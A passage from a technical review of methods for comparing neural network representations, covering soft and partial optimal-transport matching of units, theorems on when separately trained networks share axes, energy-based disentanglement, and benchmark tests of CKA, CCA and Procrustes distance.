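where xᵢ and yⱼ are tuning curves. This is the assignment problem, familiar from giving N workers N jobs at the lowest total cost.

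The standard solution starts by allowing fractions. Pᵢⱼ may be any non-negative number, as long as every row and column of P sums to 1. This allows more matrices but doesn't change the minimum. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Because the objective is linear in P, its value at P is the same weighted average of its values at those permutations, so it cannot be lower than the smallest value among them. With two units, for example, P has *t* on the diagonal and 1 − *t* off it, and the objective rises linearly from 4.69 at *t* = 0 to 16 at *t* = 1.

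With fractions allowed, the problem is a linear program, for which fast algorithms exist. Khosla and Williams give a running time proportional to *n*³ log *n* for *n* units, which is slow for very wide layers but practical for many others.

### Semi-matching

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched units between image networks trained from different random starting weights. The researchers used correlation because it ignores the scale of a unit's activity. When they used mutual information instead, which can detect non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

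Besides one-to-one matching, they used a looser rule called semi-matching, in which each unit of X takes the most similar unit of Y, even if another unit has already taken it:

semi-matching score = (1/Nₓ) Σᵢ maxⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Semi-matching always scores at least as high as one-to-one matching because it has fewer constraints. Li and colleagues give an example in which semi-matching seems fairer. If one network uses six filters to represent human faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, while semi-matching lets two of the six filters share a partner.

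But semi-matching can make a wide network look similar to networks that are unlike each other. Khosla and Williams show this with three networks of 3, 3 and 6 units. The first two, X and Y, are uncorrelated, so their score is 0. The third, Z, contains a copy of every unit in both, so X and Y each score 1 against Z. Anyone who reads these scores as similarities would expect X and Y to resemble each other. The score also depends on direction. Starting from Z, only half the units have a match in X, so the score is 1/2. Requiring each unit of X to be matched to a different unit of Z does not lower X's score against Z, since Z has enough units for all of them.

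### Soft matching distance

Khosla and Williams keep the requirement that every unit on both sides takes part, but let a unit divide itself among several partners. Each of the Nₓ units of X holds a share 1/Nₓ of some material, and each of the N_y units of Y needs a share 1/N_y. Pᵢⱼ is now the amount that goes from unit *i* to unit *j*, subject to

Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = 1/Nₓ for every *i*, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = 1/N_y for every *j*.

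The cost of moving one unit of material is the squared distance between the two tuning curves. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest total cost:

d(X, Y) = √(min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

When the networks have the same width, the best plan is again a permutation, and the distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

Soft matching is a case of optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Each unit is a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs (its tuning curve), and a network is the set of these points. The soft matching distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two such sets. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

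Expanding the cost gives a version in terms of correlations:

‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖yⱼ‖² − 2xᵢᵀyⱼ.

The row and column constraints fix how much each unit contributes, so the first two terms add up to the same total for every plan. The cheapest plan is therefore the one with the largest sum of Pᵢⱼxᵢᵀyⱼ. If every tuning curve has mean 0 and length 1, the dot products are correlations, and

soft matching score = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ), with d² = 2 − 2 × score.

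The score is the expected correlation of a pair of units drawn at random with probabilities Pᵢⱼ. In the two-unit example it is 0.71, and multiplying one unit of X by ten does not change it.

In the three-network example, each unit of X holds 1/3 of the material, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6. The other half must go to units copied from Y, which are uncorrelated with the X unit, so the score is 1/2 in both directions.

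The score depends on the proportions of units as well as their tuning. X scores 1 against a network with units (*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*), since duplicating every unit leaves the proportions unchanged. But against (*a*, *a*, *b*), a sixth of the material has to move between *b* and *a*, so the score is 5/6. Li and colleagues' two face networks would lose some similarity in the same way.

Papers do not all compute the score from the plan in the same way, so their scores are not always comparable. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the plan to predict each unit of one network from its partners in the other, then averages the correlations between predicted and actual responses. The choice of method usually makes no difference for networks of equal width. But if the plan for X and Z matches each unit of X with its copy and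 one unrelated unit, predicting X from Z gives 0.71, because the sum of two uncorrelated curves has that correlation with either one. Predicting Z from X gives 0.50.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that soft matching is too strict. They trained copies of an image network from different random seeds, with noise that imitated real neurons, and checked whether each measure could recognise the same layer in different copies. To compare soft matching with regression, they turned the transport plan into predictions and calculated R² on new images. They then computed a silhouette score for each layer,

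(*B* − *A*) / max(*A*, *B*),

where *A* is its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and *B* its average dissimilarity to different layers. Soft matching did worse than ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, on both predictions and silhouette scores. It also rated layers 2 and 3 as dissimilar even compared with layers 2 and 4, which are further apart.

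This is a good reason not to use soft matching alone to identify layers. It is weaker evidence against soft matching as a measure of axes, because the score should fall when the axes differ. In the two-unit example, matching explains half the variance and regression explains all of it, and the difference is due entirely to the rotation. Thobani and colleagues suggest that the right set of transformations may lie between those of the two methods, allowing some mixing within limited groups of units.

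### Leaving some units unmatched

Soft matching must find a use for every unit, including dead channels, noisy voxels and units that exist in only one of the networks. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, therefore match only a fraction *s* of the material. The constraints become

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/Nₓ, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N_y, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = *s*.

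At *s* = 1 this is ordinary soft matching. At lower values, the cheapest plan leaves out the units that are hardest to match.

Kapoor and colleagues choose *s* by computing the lowest cost for a series of values and plotting it against the unmatched fraction, 1 − *s*. The cost falls steeply while the plan drops bad matches, then levels off. They choose the value at the elbow, where the curve bends most, by finding the largest second difference, cost(*k*+1) − 2 cost(*k*) + cost(*k*−1), along the series. A smooth curve has no real elbow, and the procedure then often picks a value near one end. They recommend looking at the plot and, if the bend is unclear, summarising the whole curve by the area under it.

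One test of the method used two artificial populations, of 120 and 190 units. In each, 100 units had a true partner in the other population and the rest were pure noise. The elbow came at an unmatched fraction of 90/190, exactly the larger population's share of noise units. Ordinary soft matching had to pair the noise units with other units.

Another simulation compared how many units two models share with a reference population of 100. Model A had counterparts of all 100 units, plus 60 noise units. Model B had 100 units, only 80 of which had counterparts in the reference.

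| Method | Model A | Model B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 | B |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 | A |

The row and column constraints lead to the wrong choice because they allow at most 100/160 of the material to move between true partners in model A, but up to 80/100 in model B. Even the partial scores are well below 1, because partners in these simulations depend on the same underlying factors but with independently drawn weights.

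Model A is the right answer if the extra units are noise from the recording. If they are really part of the model, its lower score under ordinary soft matching is defensible, since more than a third of its units do not resemble any unit in the reference. Partial scores also need to be reported with *s*, because the average correlation approaches that of the single best pair as *s* approaches 0. Even very different networks can therefore score highly if *s* is small enough.

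Partial matching can violate the triangle inequality. For example, three networks could have units (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*) and (*c*, *d*), where all four factors are independent and *s* = 1/2. The first two networks match perfectly on *b* and the last two on *c*, so both distances are 0. The first and third share no factors, so their distance is 1/2 when the cost is cosine distance. Kapoor and colleagues mention newer forms of partial transport that satisfy the inequality.

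One partial match takes about as long as an ordinary one, *n*³ log *n*, though finding the elbow requires several. Partial matching saves time when researchers want to know which units match best. The brute-force method removes one unit at a time and repeats the matching. Kapoor and colleagues give its running time as *n*⁴ log *n*, but their algorithm tests every remaining unit again after each removal, which brings it closer to *n*⁵ log *n*. In their tests on image networks and brain scans, a single partial match found nearly the same well-matched group. Ranking units by their correlations under one ordinary soft matching plan was also fast, but it often discarded units that were important for the alignment.

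### Matching layers and units together

All these methods compare one layer with another. To compare whole networks, researchers usually pair each layer with its most similar layer in the other network. This is semi-matching applied to layers instead of units, so one layer can be matched to many others while some are matched to none.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) applies optimal transport twice. The inner step soft-matches the units of every pair of layers, one from each network, and records the transport cost. The outer step uses these costs to match the layers. If the networks have L and M layers, each layer of the first distributes a total weight of 1/L, and each layer of the second receives a total of 1/M. Networks of equal depth get a one-to-one matching of layers. When a two-layer network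 is matched to a three-layer one, the first layer of the shallower network might give 1/3 to the first layer of the deeper one and its remaining 1/6 to the second.

The two plans together predict every unit of one network from units in one or more layers of the other. The overall score is the average correlation between predicted and actual responses on new inputs. For two Llama language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the score was 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer was paired only with its best match. The method also tended to match early layers with early ones and late layers with late ones, although the calculation doesn't use layer order.

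Better layer matching may not explain the whole improvement. When Shah and Khosla shuffled the layer assignments but kept the best unit matching within each pair, the Llama score was still 0.510. The shuffled version beat the best-partner method in four of their six comparisons of language models. They attribute its strong performance to the unit matching, but the best-partner method also has optimal unit matching. The shuffled version probably also does well because it still averages predictions from several layers, which can reduce noise.

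The outer step must also use every layer, so it can force poor matches between layers just as soft matching does between units. Its running time grows as L²*n*³ log *n* for networks with L layers each. Shah and Khosla describe a version that also finds the best rotation for each pair of layers. Rotation raised the score for one pair of vision models from 0.149 to 0.788, but allowing arbitrary rotations means the comparison no longer tests whether the networks share axes.

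### Shared mixtures and rotated baselines

Two networks can have a high matching score even if their matched units mix several factors. For example, two copies of network Y have a score of 1. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) state in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that if the units of two networks are weighted sums of the same uncorrelated features, all with the same variance, the networks' one-to-one score depends only on the weights. The score is 1 when both networks use the same mixtures, regardless of how many features each mixture contains.

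Conversely, networks with the same features can score poorly because their units mix those features differently. If each unit of one network carries a single feature and each unit of the other mixes *n* features equally, matched units have a correlation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. If the units of both networks mix features in pairs, but one network uses the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on while the other uses (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the correlation between matched units is 0.5.

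Longon and colleagues found this effect in small networks trained to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Two training runs usually mixed their shared features in different ways, and almost every unit's mixture had a correlation below 0.5 with its closest counterpart. They then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features and matched those instead of the units. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two runs had stored few of the same features.

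A low matching score may mean that the networks have different features, different mixtures of the same features, or noisy units. It does not by itself show that the axes are arbitrary, because the score that arbitrary axes would produce varies greatly. In a layer of 1,000 uncorrelated units with equal variance, a unit's best partner in a randomly rotated copy has a correlation of only about 0.1, so a matching score of 0.3 would be strong evidence of shared axes. But if one component dominates the activity, almost any mixture of units correlates strongly with it, so rotated units can also have strongly correlated partners.

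With only two units, the baseline also depends on whether the score uses signed or absolute correlations. With signed correlations, randomly rotated copies of network X score 0.32 on average against the original, and a quarter of all rotations score at least as high as Y's 0.71. With absolute correlations, the average is 0.90, and 0.71 is the lowest possible score for a rotation. The baseline should therefore use the same scoring rule as the original comparison, and the spread of rotated scores matters as well as their mean.

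Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, build this baseline into the score of each neuron. They find its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtract its highest correlation with any unit in a randomly rotated version of that model:

excess correlation of neuron *i* = average over models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ).

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with an original neuron and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with a rotated unit. The rotation is approximate because they multiply the activations by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers. They call neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal but say that no threshold is principled. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same baseline and threshold to follow neurons through training.

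*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a different baseline. It counts pairs of neurons in different models that are each other's closest match, then shuffles the inputs for one model so that the responses no longer correspond. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained after shuffling, so the matches do not come merely from searching through so many neurons. But shuffling destroys everything the two models have in common, including their geometry, so a large drop does not show that they share axes. A random rotation tests for shared axes because it preserves the geometry and changes only the axes.

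## Theorems on when networks must share axes

Matching units is worthwhile only if axes matter. According to the argument illustrated earlier with the two-layer linear network, the basis is arbitrary because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map. Strictly, this argument implies that the geometry of a representation doesn't matter either, since an invertible map can stretch distances, but people who accept it usually conclude that only the geometry matters.

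Early evidence from trained networks was mixed. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) contrast two findings in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2014) reported that many different directions in a hidden layer look semantically coherent. David Bau and colleagues (2017) found that directions close to the axes match human concepts better than random directions do.

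### What a later layer can undo

The argument fails when a function such as ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, comes before the correcting weights.

In the two-unit example, the rotation Q turns network X into network Y. To reproduce its effect after a ReLU, a matrix B would have to satisfy ReLU(Qx) = B·ReLU(x) for every x. With x = (1, 0), the first column of B must be (1, 1)/√2, and with x = (0, 1), the second must be (1, 0)/√2. B then sends (1, 1) to (√2, 1/√2), but ReLU(Q(1, 1)) is (√2, 0), so no such matrix exists.

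Godfrey and colleagues identified which invertible linear maps, applied just before an activation function, the next layer can undo. For an activation function σ, they define the intertwiner group as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

| Activation function | Maps in the group |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Every invertible matrix |
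| ReLU | Reordering units and rescaling each by a positive number |
| Leaky ReLU with two different slopes | Same as ReLU |
| Sigmoid | Reordering only |
| Gaussian bump, exp(−x²/2) | Reordering and sign flips |
| Power, xᵈ with d of at least 2 | Reordering and rescaling by any non-zero number |

The ReLU group also distinguishes the axes from other directions. Godfrey and colleagues proved that if the group maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, every ray in the set lies along an axis. For example, rescaling one unit can move the ray through (1, 1) to the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, so no finite set that the group maps onto itself can contain it.

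This is a reason to use permutation matching in ReLU networks. Klabunde and colleagues note that Procrustes distance can be made to respect this group by scaling every tuning curve to the same length and allowing only permutations.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed the input to one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. They also counted the units in larger image networks that matched a predefined concept. In a standard ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated the representation. When they removed the ReLU from the ends of the network's blocks, rotation no longer reduced the count. This is what the theory predicts, though the modified network had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation.

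The symmetries explain less about separately trained networks. They guarantee only that every network has reordered and rescaled copies that compute the same function, so training could still lead to a different solution with different axes. *Relative Representations* (2024) nevertheless offers the symmetries as a reason why networks with different starting weights develop similar structure.

Godfrey and colleagues' own "stitching" experiment suggests that it partly does. They joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a simple connecting layer. An arbitrary affine connection preserved nearly all the accuracy. A connection that could only reorder and rescale channels lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer, which is a small loss for such a restricted map but clearly larger than the affine connection's.

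### From affine agreement to matching axes

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a theorem about when separate solutions to the same task share axes. Let z be the vector of inputs to a layer's nonlinearity. Networks A and B agree weakly at that layer if a one-to-one affine map turns A's z into B's for every input. They agree strongly if each axis of A matches a different axis of B, up to a non-zero factor. The theorem states that if A and B agree weakly at two adjacent layers, every axis that the task uses in the earlier layer has such a match.

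A ReLU axis counts as used if the unit's pre-activation is negative for some inputs and positive for others, and the next layer gives the unit's output a non-zero weight. No other unit may bend in exactly the same place.

The proof follows the bends, or kinks, that ReLUs create. Write Φᴬ and Φᴮ for the step from one layer's z to the next. Weak agreement at both layers implies

Φᴮ(E₁z) = E₂Φᴬ(z),

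where E₁ and E₂ are the affine maps for the two layers. As z crosses the surface where unit *j* of A equals zero, the slope of Φᴬ jumps by an amount proportional to the unit's outgoing weights. E₂ cannot erase the jump, because it never collapses a direction. The left-hand side must therefore bend in the same place, and it can bend only where some unit of B equals zero. So a unit of A and a unit of B are zero on the same flat surface. Two non-constant affine functions with the same zero surface are multiples of each other, which gives the match.

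In the two-unit example, let *a* and *b* vary continuously between −1 and +1. X and Y agree weakly, since one is a rotation of the other. But after a ReLU, the outputs of X bend along the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, while those of Y bend along the two diagonals. If the next layer uses both units, no affine map of that layer's outputs can make the two networks agree. This proof needs more than the original four inputs, because isolated points don't determine where a function bends.

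For the smooth function softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), Yamins and Nayebi replace kinks with curvature and obtain matches without any rescaling. For ReLU, the factor can even be negative. Suppose A has one unit, *z*, between −1 and 1, and B has two, −*z* and *z* + 2. The second is always positive, so its ReLU does nothing, and

ReLU(−z) + ReLU(z + 2) − 2 = ReLU(z).

The next layers can be identical, and *z* matches −*z* under the theorem. Yet if *z* is uniformly distributed, their ReLU outputs have a correlation of −0.6. A matching score computed after the ReLU could therefore miss a match that is perfect under the theorem.

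### How many axes must match

Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by the number of axes it needs. Let *m* be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given architecture can reach a given loss at that layer, and *d* the layer's width in network A. Then

fraction of A's axes that match ≥ *m*/*d*.

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600, at least 60% of the axes match. If the task needs only 50, at least 5% match, and more will match if the network uses more units than that.

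Real networks never agree exactly, so there is also a soft version. It counts an axis as aligned if its similarity to a partner reaches a threshold θ:

aligned fraction ≥ *m*/*d* − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²*d*).

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the root-mean-square errors of the two affine maps, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which B's next weights can stretch a vector, and κ is a constant that depends on θ and the family of networks. In the 1,000-unit layer, if the bracket equals 1, the guarantee falls from 60% to 50% when κ is 0.1 and disappears when κ is 0.04.

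Nobody has calculated κ for an actual architecture. The proof shows only that κ is positive, because otherwise a sequence of networks could approach perfect weak agreement while some axes stayed misaligned, and its limit would contradict the exact theorem. The theorem therefore predicts that axes align as networks converge, but how close the networks must be is still unknown.

The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between two curves to the sum of their lengths, after the best rescaling. Two uncorrelated units with mean zero score 0.29. The units of X and Y, which are 45 degrees apart, score 0.62, so only a threshold well above 0.62 would distinguish shared axes from thoroughly mixed ones.

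### Working backwards from the output

The first theorem assumes agreement at two adjacent layers. A second explains how that agreement could arise. Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two networks agree weakly at a final layer, then under certain conditions they agree strongly at the layer before, and so on back through the network. They call this zippering, after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues observed in image networks.

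The first condition, minimality, requires each unit in a layer to make a nonlinear contribution of its own, so that no unit is redundant. Without this condition, a pair of units could pass a value on unchanged, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If one network had a block of such pairs early on and another had it later, the two networks could compute the same outputs with different layers.

Minimality excludes most of these cases. The rest require specially tuned weights, so the theorem holds for generic parameters, meaning that it would fail with probability zero if the weights were drawn at random. Training does not draw weights at random, and although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptional weights, they leave the question open. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Pro contributed to this part of the work, including the definition of minimality for softplus networks.

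The soft version also requires regular Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is its matrix of derivatives, and it is regular if the layer does not flatten any direction completely. Otherwise, a large disagreement in an early layer could vanish before the output. Let *L* limit how much an error can grow when one traces it back through a layer. For a small enough final error *e*,

aligned fraction ≥ 1 − *e*² × (product of the *L*² of all layers in between) / ((1 − θ)²*d*).

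With *e* = 0.1, θ = 0.9, layers of 1,000 units and *L* = 2 throughout, the formula guarantees that 99.6% of axes align one layer back. The guarantee falls to 93.6% three layers back and 74.4% four layers back, and disappears at five. These input values are invented, but the product weakens the bound quickly in any deep network whose *L* exceeds 1.

### Transformers

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its results to it. The layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the input, and the MLP, a small network with a hidden layer and a nonlinearity on each hidden unit.

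The theorems apply to the MLP's hidden units much as they do to an ordinary ReLU layer. Attention heads also match under further conditions, but only as whole heads, because one can change the coordinates inside a head without affecting its output.

The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind, and Yamins and Nayebi formalise the argument that its basis is arbitrary. They multiply the residual stream of an idealised transformer by an invertible matrix R at every layer. They then adjust every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to compensate for R, so the network computes the same function. For almost any R, no coordinate of the new stream is a multiple of an old one. Two residual streams can therefore match perfectly up to an affine map and share no axes.

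Actual transformers usually apply LayerNorm before each part. LayerNorm subtracts the mean over the units and divides by their standard deviation, which rules out most choices of R. It still permits any rotation that leaves the all-ones direction fixed, provided the neighbouring weights absorb LayerNorm's learned scaling, and such rotations can mix all the coordinates.

An earlier comparison of vision transformers found good agreement under linear measures but little evidence of shared axes. Yamins and Nayebi respond that the comparison used the residual stream, where their theory predicts no shared axes. They predict that the MLP's hidden units should match, which could be tested. Shared axes in the residual stream are still possible, because the optimizer could favor particular axes there even though the architecture does not.

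### Duplicated units

Strong agreement depends on the set of axes, not on how many units share each one. Suppose one network has ten copies of *a* and one of *b*, while another has one copy of *a* and ten of *b*. They have the same axes, and regression predicts each perfectly from the other. But their linear CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20, and RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation gives 0.5. Both measures depend on distances, and each copy of a unit adds to those distances.

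Soft matching gives an even lower score, 0.18, because it requires the proportions of units to agree. Semi-matching, which lets many units share a partner, gives a score of 1. Yamins and Nayebi have not extended their theorems to either measure, but their definition of strong agreement is closer to semi-matching.

For RSA and CKA, they propose removing the redundant part of the representation before comparing the rest. They add that uneven sampling can have the same effect as duplication. If an electrode array records mostly one type of neuron, the measured geometry will overweight whatever those neurons encode.

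### How far the theorems reach

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot" because, for minimal networks that solve hard tasks, even similar outputs would force the axes to agree, so a loose measure and a strict one should give the same result. This seems right if the premises hold, but researchers use similarity measures largely to find out how far two systems agree. Duplication alone can make the scores differ widely, and Yamins and Nayebi themselves cite a comparison across many models in which scores from ridge regression, RSA and CKA correlated with one another at only 0.64 to 0.73.

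Minimality is the biggest unknown. Nobody has measured *m*/*d* in a trained network. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high, because the layers of image networks are narrow relative to the variety of images and because larger language models keep improving. The second reason is weak, since extra capacity can reduce the loss even if the task does not need most of the units in any layer. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the ratio directly by pruning layers or retraining narrower ones. Godfrey and colleagues' stitching results are a reason for caution, because their networks agreed almost perfectly up to an affine map, but reordering and rescaling channels did not fully match them.

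Networks can share axes that do not line up with the factors, as with the two-pixel images, and a task can also cause this. If a task requires a network to output ReLU(*a*+*b*) and ReLU(*a*−*b*), the output of any solution with a single ReLU layer must bend along the two diagonals. All such solutions therefore share axes that mix position with colour.

### Nonnegative activity and the cost of energy

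A separate theory does predict that axes will line up with factors. It starts from the facts that biological neurons cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) considered codes in which each unit is a weighted sum of independent factors plus a constant bias. They looked for the code with the lowest mean squared activity, holding the total variance fixed so that the code could not save energy by silencing its units.

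The two networks use different amounts of energy because their biases differ. Each unit's bias has to raise its lowest value to zero, and a unit that mixes factors has a lower minimum, so it needs a larger bias. In network X, each unit has a minimum of −1 and needs a bias of 1. The total energy is the variance, 2, plus the squared biases, 1 + 1, which makes 4. In network Y, each unit has a minimum of −√2 and needs a bias of √2, so the total energy is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The mixed code uses 50% more energy to represent the same information.

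If each factor ranges from −*r* to *r* and factor *k* has weight M_jk in unit *j*, the smallest bias is *r* times the sum of the |M_jk|. Squaring this bias produces cross terms |M_jk||M_jl|, which vanish only if each unit has at most one non-zero weight. Every code with the lowest energy is therefore strictly disentangled.

Whittington and colleagues extended this to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, but later corrected the theorem. The published version is false because it did not require the code to be a linear function of the factors. In their counterexample, *a* and *b* are uniform between −1 and 1, and four units encode the positive and negative parts of (*a*+*b*)/√2 and (*a*−*b*)/√2. Every unit responds to both factors, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear one. A code made from the positive and negative parts of *a* and *b* would use the same energy,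 so minimizing energy does not favor separating the factors here.

For nonlinear networks, the support is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights. The inputs depended nonlinearly on hidden factors, and the networks had to output linear mixtures of those factors, not the factors themselves. The early layers mixed the factors, but the later ones separated them. In shallow linear networks, removing nonnegativity or either penalty left the units mixed. These results are consistent with the theorem that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model or the data, because nonnegativity and the penalties are such assumptions.

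*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that independence is a stronger requirement than necessary, and that separation depends mainly on which extreme combinations of factors occur. Suppose 40% of shapes are red and on the right, 40% are blue and on the left, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Position and colour now have a correlation of 0.6, but all four combinations still occur, so the biases stay the same. The separate code therefore still has an energy of 4, and the rotated one 6.

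Suppose instead that only one factor is nonzero at a time, and that the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally common. The factors are uncorrelated, but they never reach their lowest values together. A code with a separate unit for each factor has a total variance of 1 and needs a bias of 1 in each unit. The squared biases add 2, for a total of 3. The units (*a*+*b*)/√2 and (*a*−*b*)/√2 have the same total variance but need biases of only 1/√2. Their squared biases add 1, for a total of 2, so mixing the factors gives the lower total.

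Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact test for linear autoencoders. They compute an ellipse from the factors' minimum values and correlations. The optimal code separates the factors if and only if the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every point, encloses that ellipse. In the uncorrelated examples above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) encloses it, but the diamond in the last example does not. Because the test depends on extremes, they could build a data set in which deleting a single input changed the optimal code from separate to mixed.

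The same trend appeared in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When Dorrell and colleagues removed extreme combinations of the two answers, the units became much more mixed. Correlations of similar strength that kept the extreme combinations had less effect, as did removing combinations from the middle of the range. Dorrell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the regularly spaced locations where grid cells fire shift towards rewards in some experiments and not in others.

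Nonnegativity can also fix the axes once the geometry is known. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions under which all optimal nonnegative codes differ only in the order of their neurons. With its biases, network X has responses at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Any rotation about the origin, other than swapping the two units, makes at least one response negative. Larger biases would allow small rotations again, but the code would use more energy than necessary.

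Brains may not be free to reorder their neurons. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that long connections take up space and use energy and that genetically distinct cell types have different roles. Swapping two neurons' responses can therefore make a circuit need more space and energy, or make it impossible to build, even though the swap would make no difference in an artificial network.

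## Tests of similarity measures on cases with known answers

Two similarity measures can both have sensible invariances and still give different results about which networks are alike. To choose between them, researchers have built test cases for which they know, or believe they know, the right answer beforehand.

### Finding the same layer in a retrained network

To test CKA, which they introduced, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same depth. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time.

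| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Regression fit | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Much of CKA's success comes from its denominator. Without it, the same sum of squared dot products found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

The CCA family did much better on transformers, whose layers all had the same width. Every measure's accuracy at matching corresponding layers was well above chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best. Differences in width may explain part of CCA's poor result on the image network.

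### Sensitivity and specificity

The layer test assumes that a new random seed makes little difference to a network. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, began with the same assumption but also required a good measure to respond to important changes (sensitivity) as well as ignore unimportant ones (specificity).

One test of specificity compared five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other model in its pair than from any other layer of its own model. By CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell between the two and separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

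To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted the deletion as detectable once the distance between the altered and intact layers exceeded the usual distance between the last layers of two models trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the remaining components to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probe's accuracy was 80% with the whole layer, and chance was 50%.

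| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain why CKA comes last. If a layer's components have variances λᵢ, comparing the layer with its truncated copy gives

linear CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components)

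cosine of the Procrustes angle = √(Σ λᵢ over kept components / Σ λᵢ over all components).

Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and 99 others have a variance of 0.5 each. Deleting the 99 removes 83% of the total variance. The Procrustes cosine falls to 0.41, but CKA is still 0.90.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a graded one. They compared every representation in a collection with the best-performing one, recording the gap in performance and the distance according to each similarity measure. The table gives the rank correlations between the performance gaps and the distances for the language models. The last three rows use sentences unlike those in training.

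| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
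| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row undermines the assumption behind the specificity test. Those models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to the seed, tracked these differences best. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance because it always scored close to the best measure. Its average on the language tests was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

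### Changing CKA while preserving behaviour

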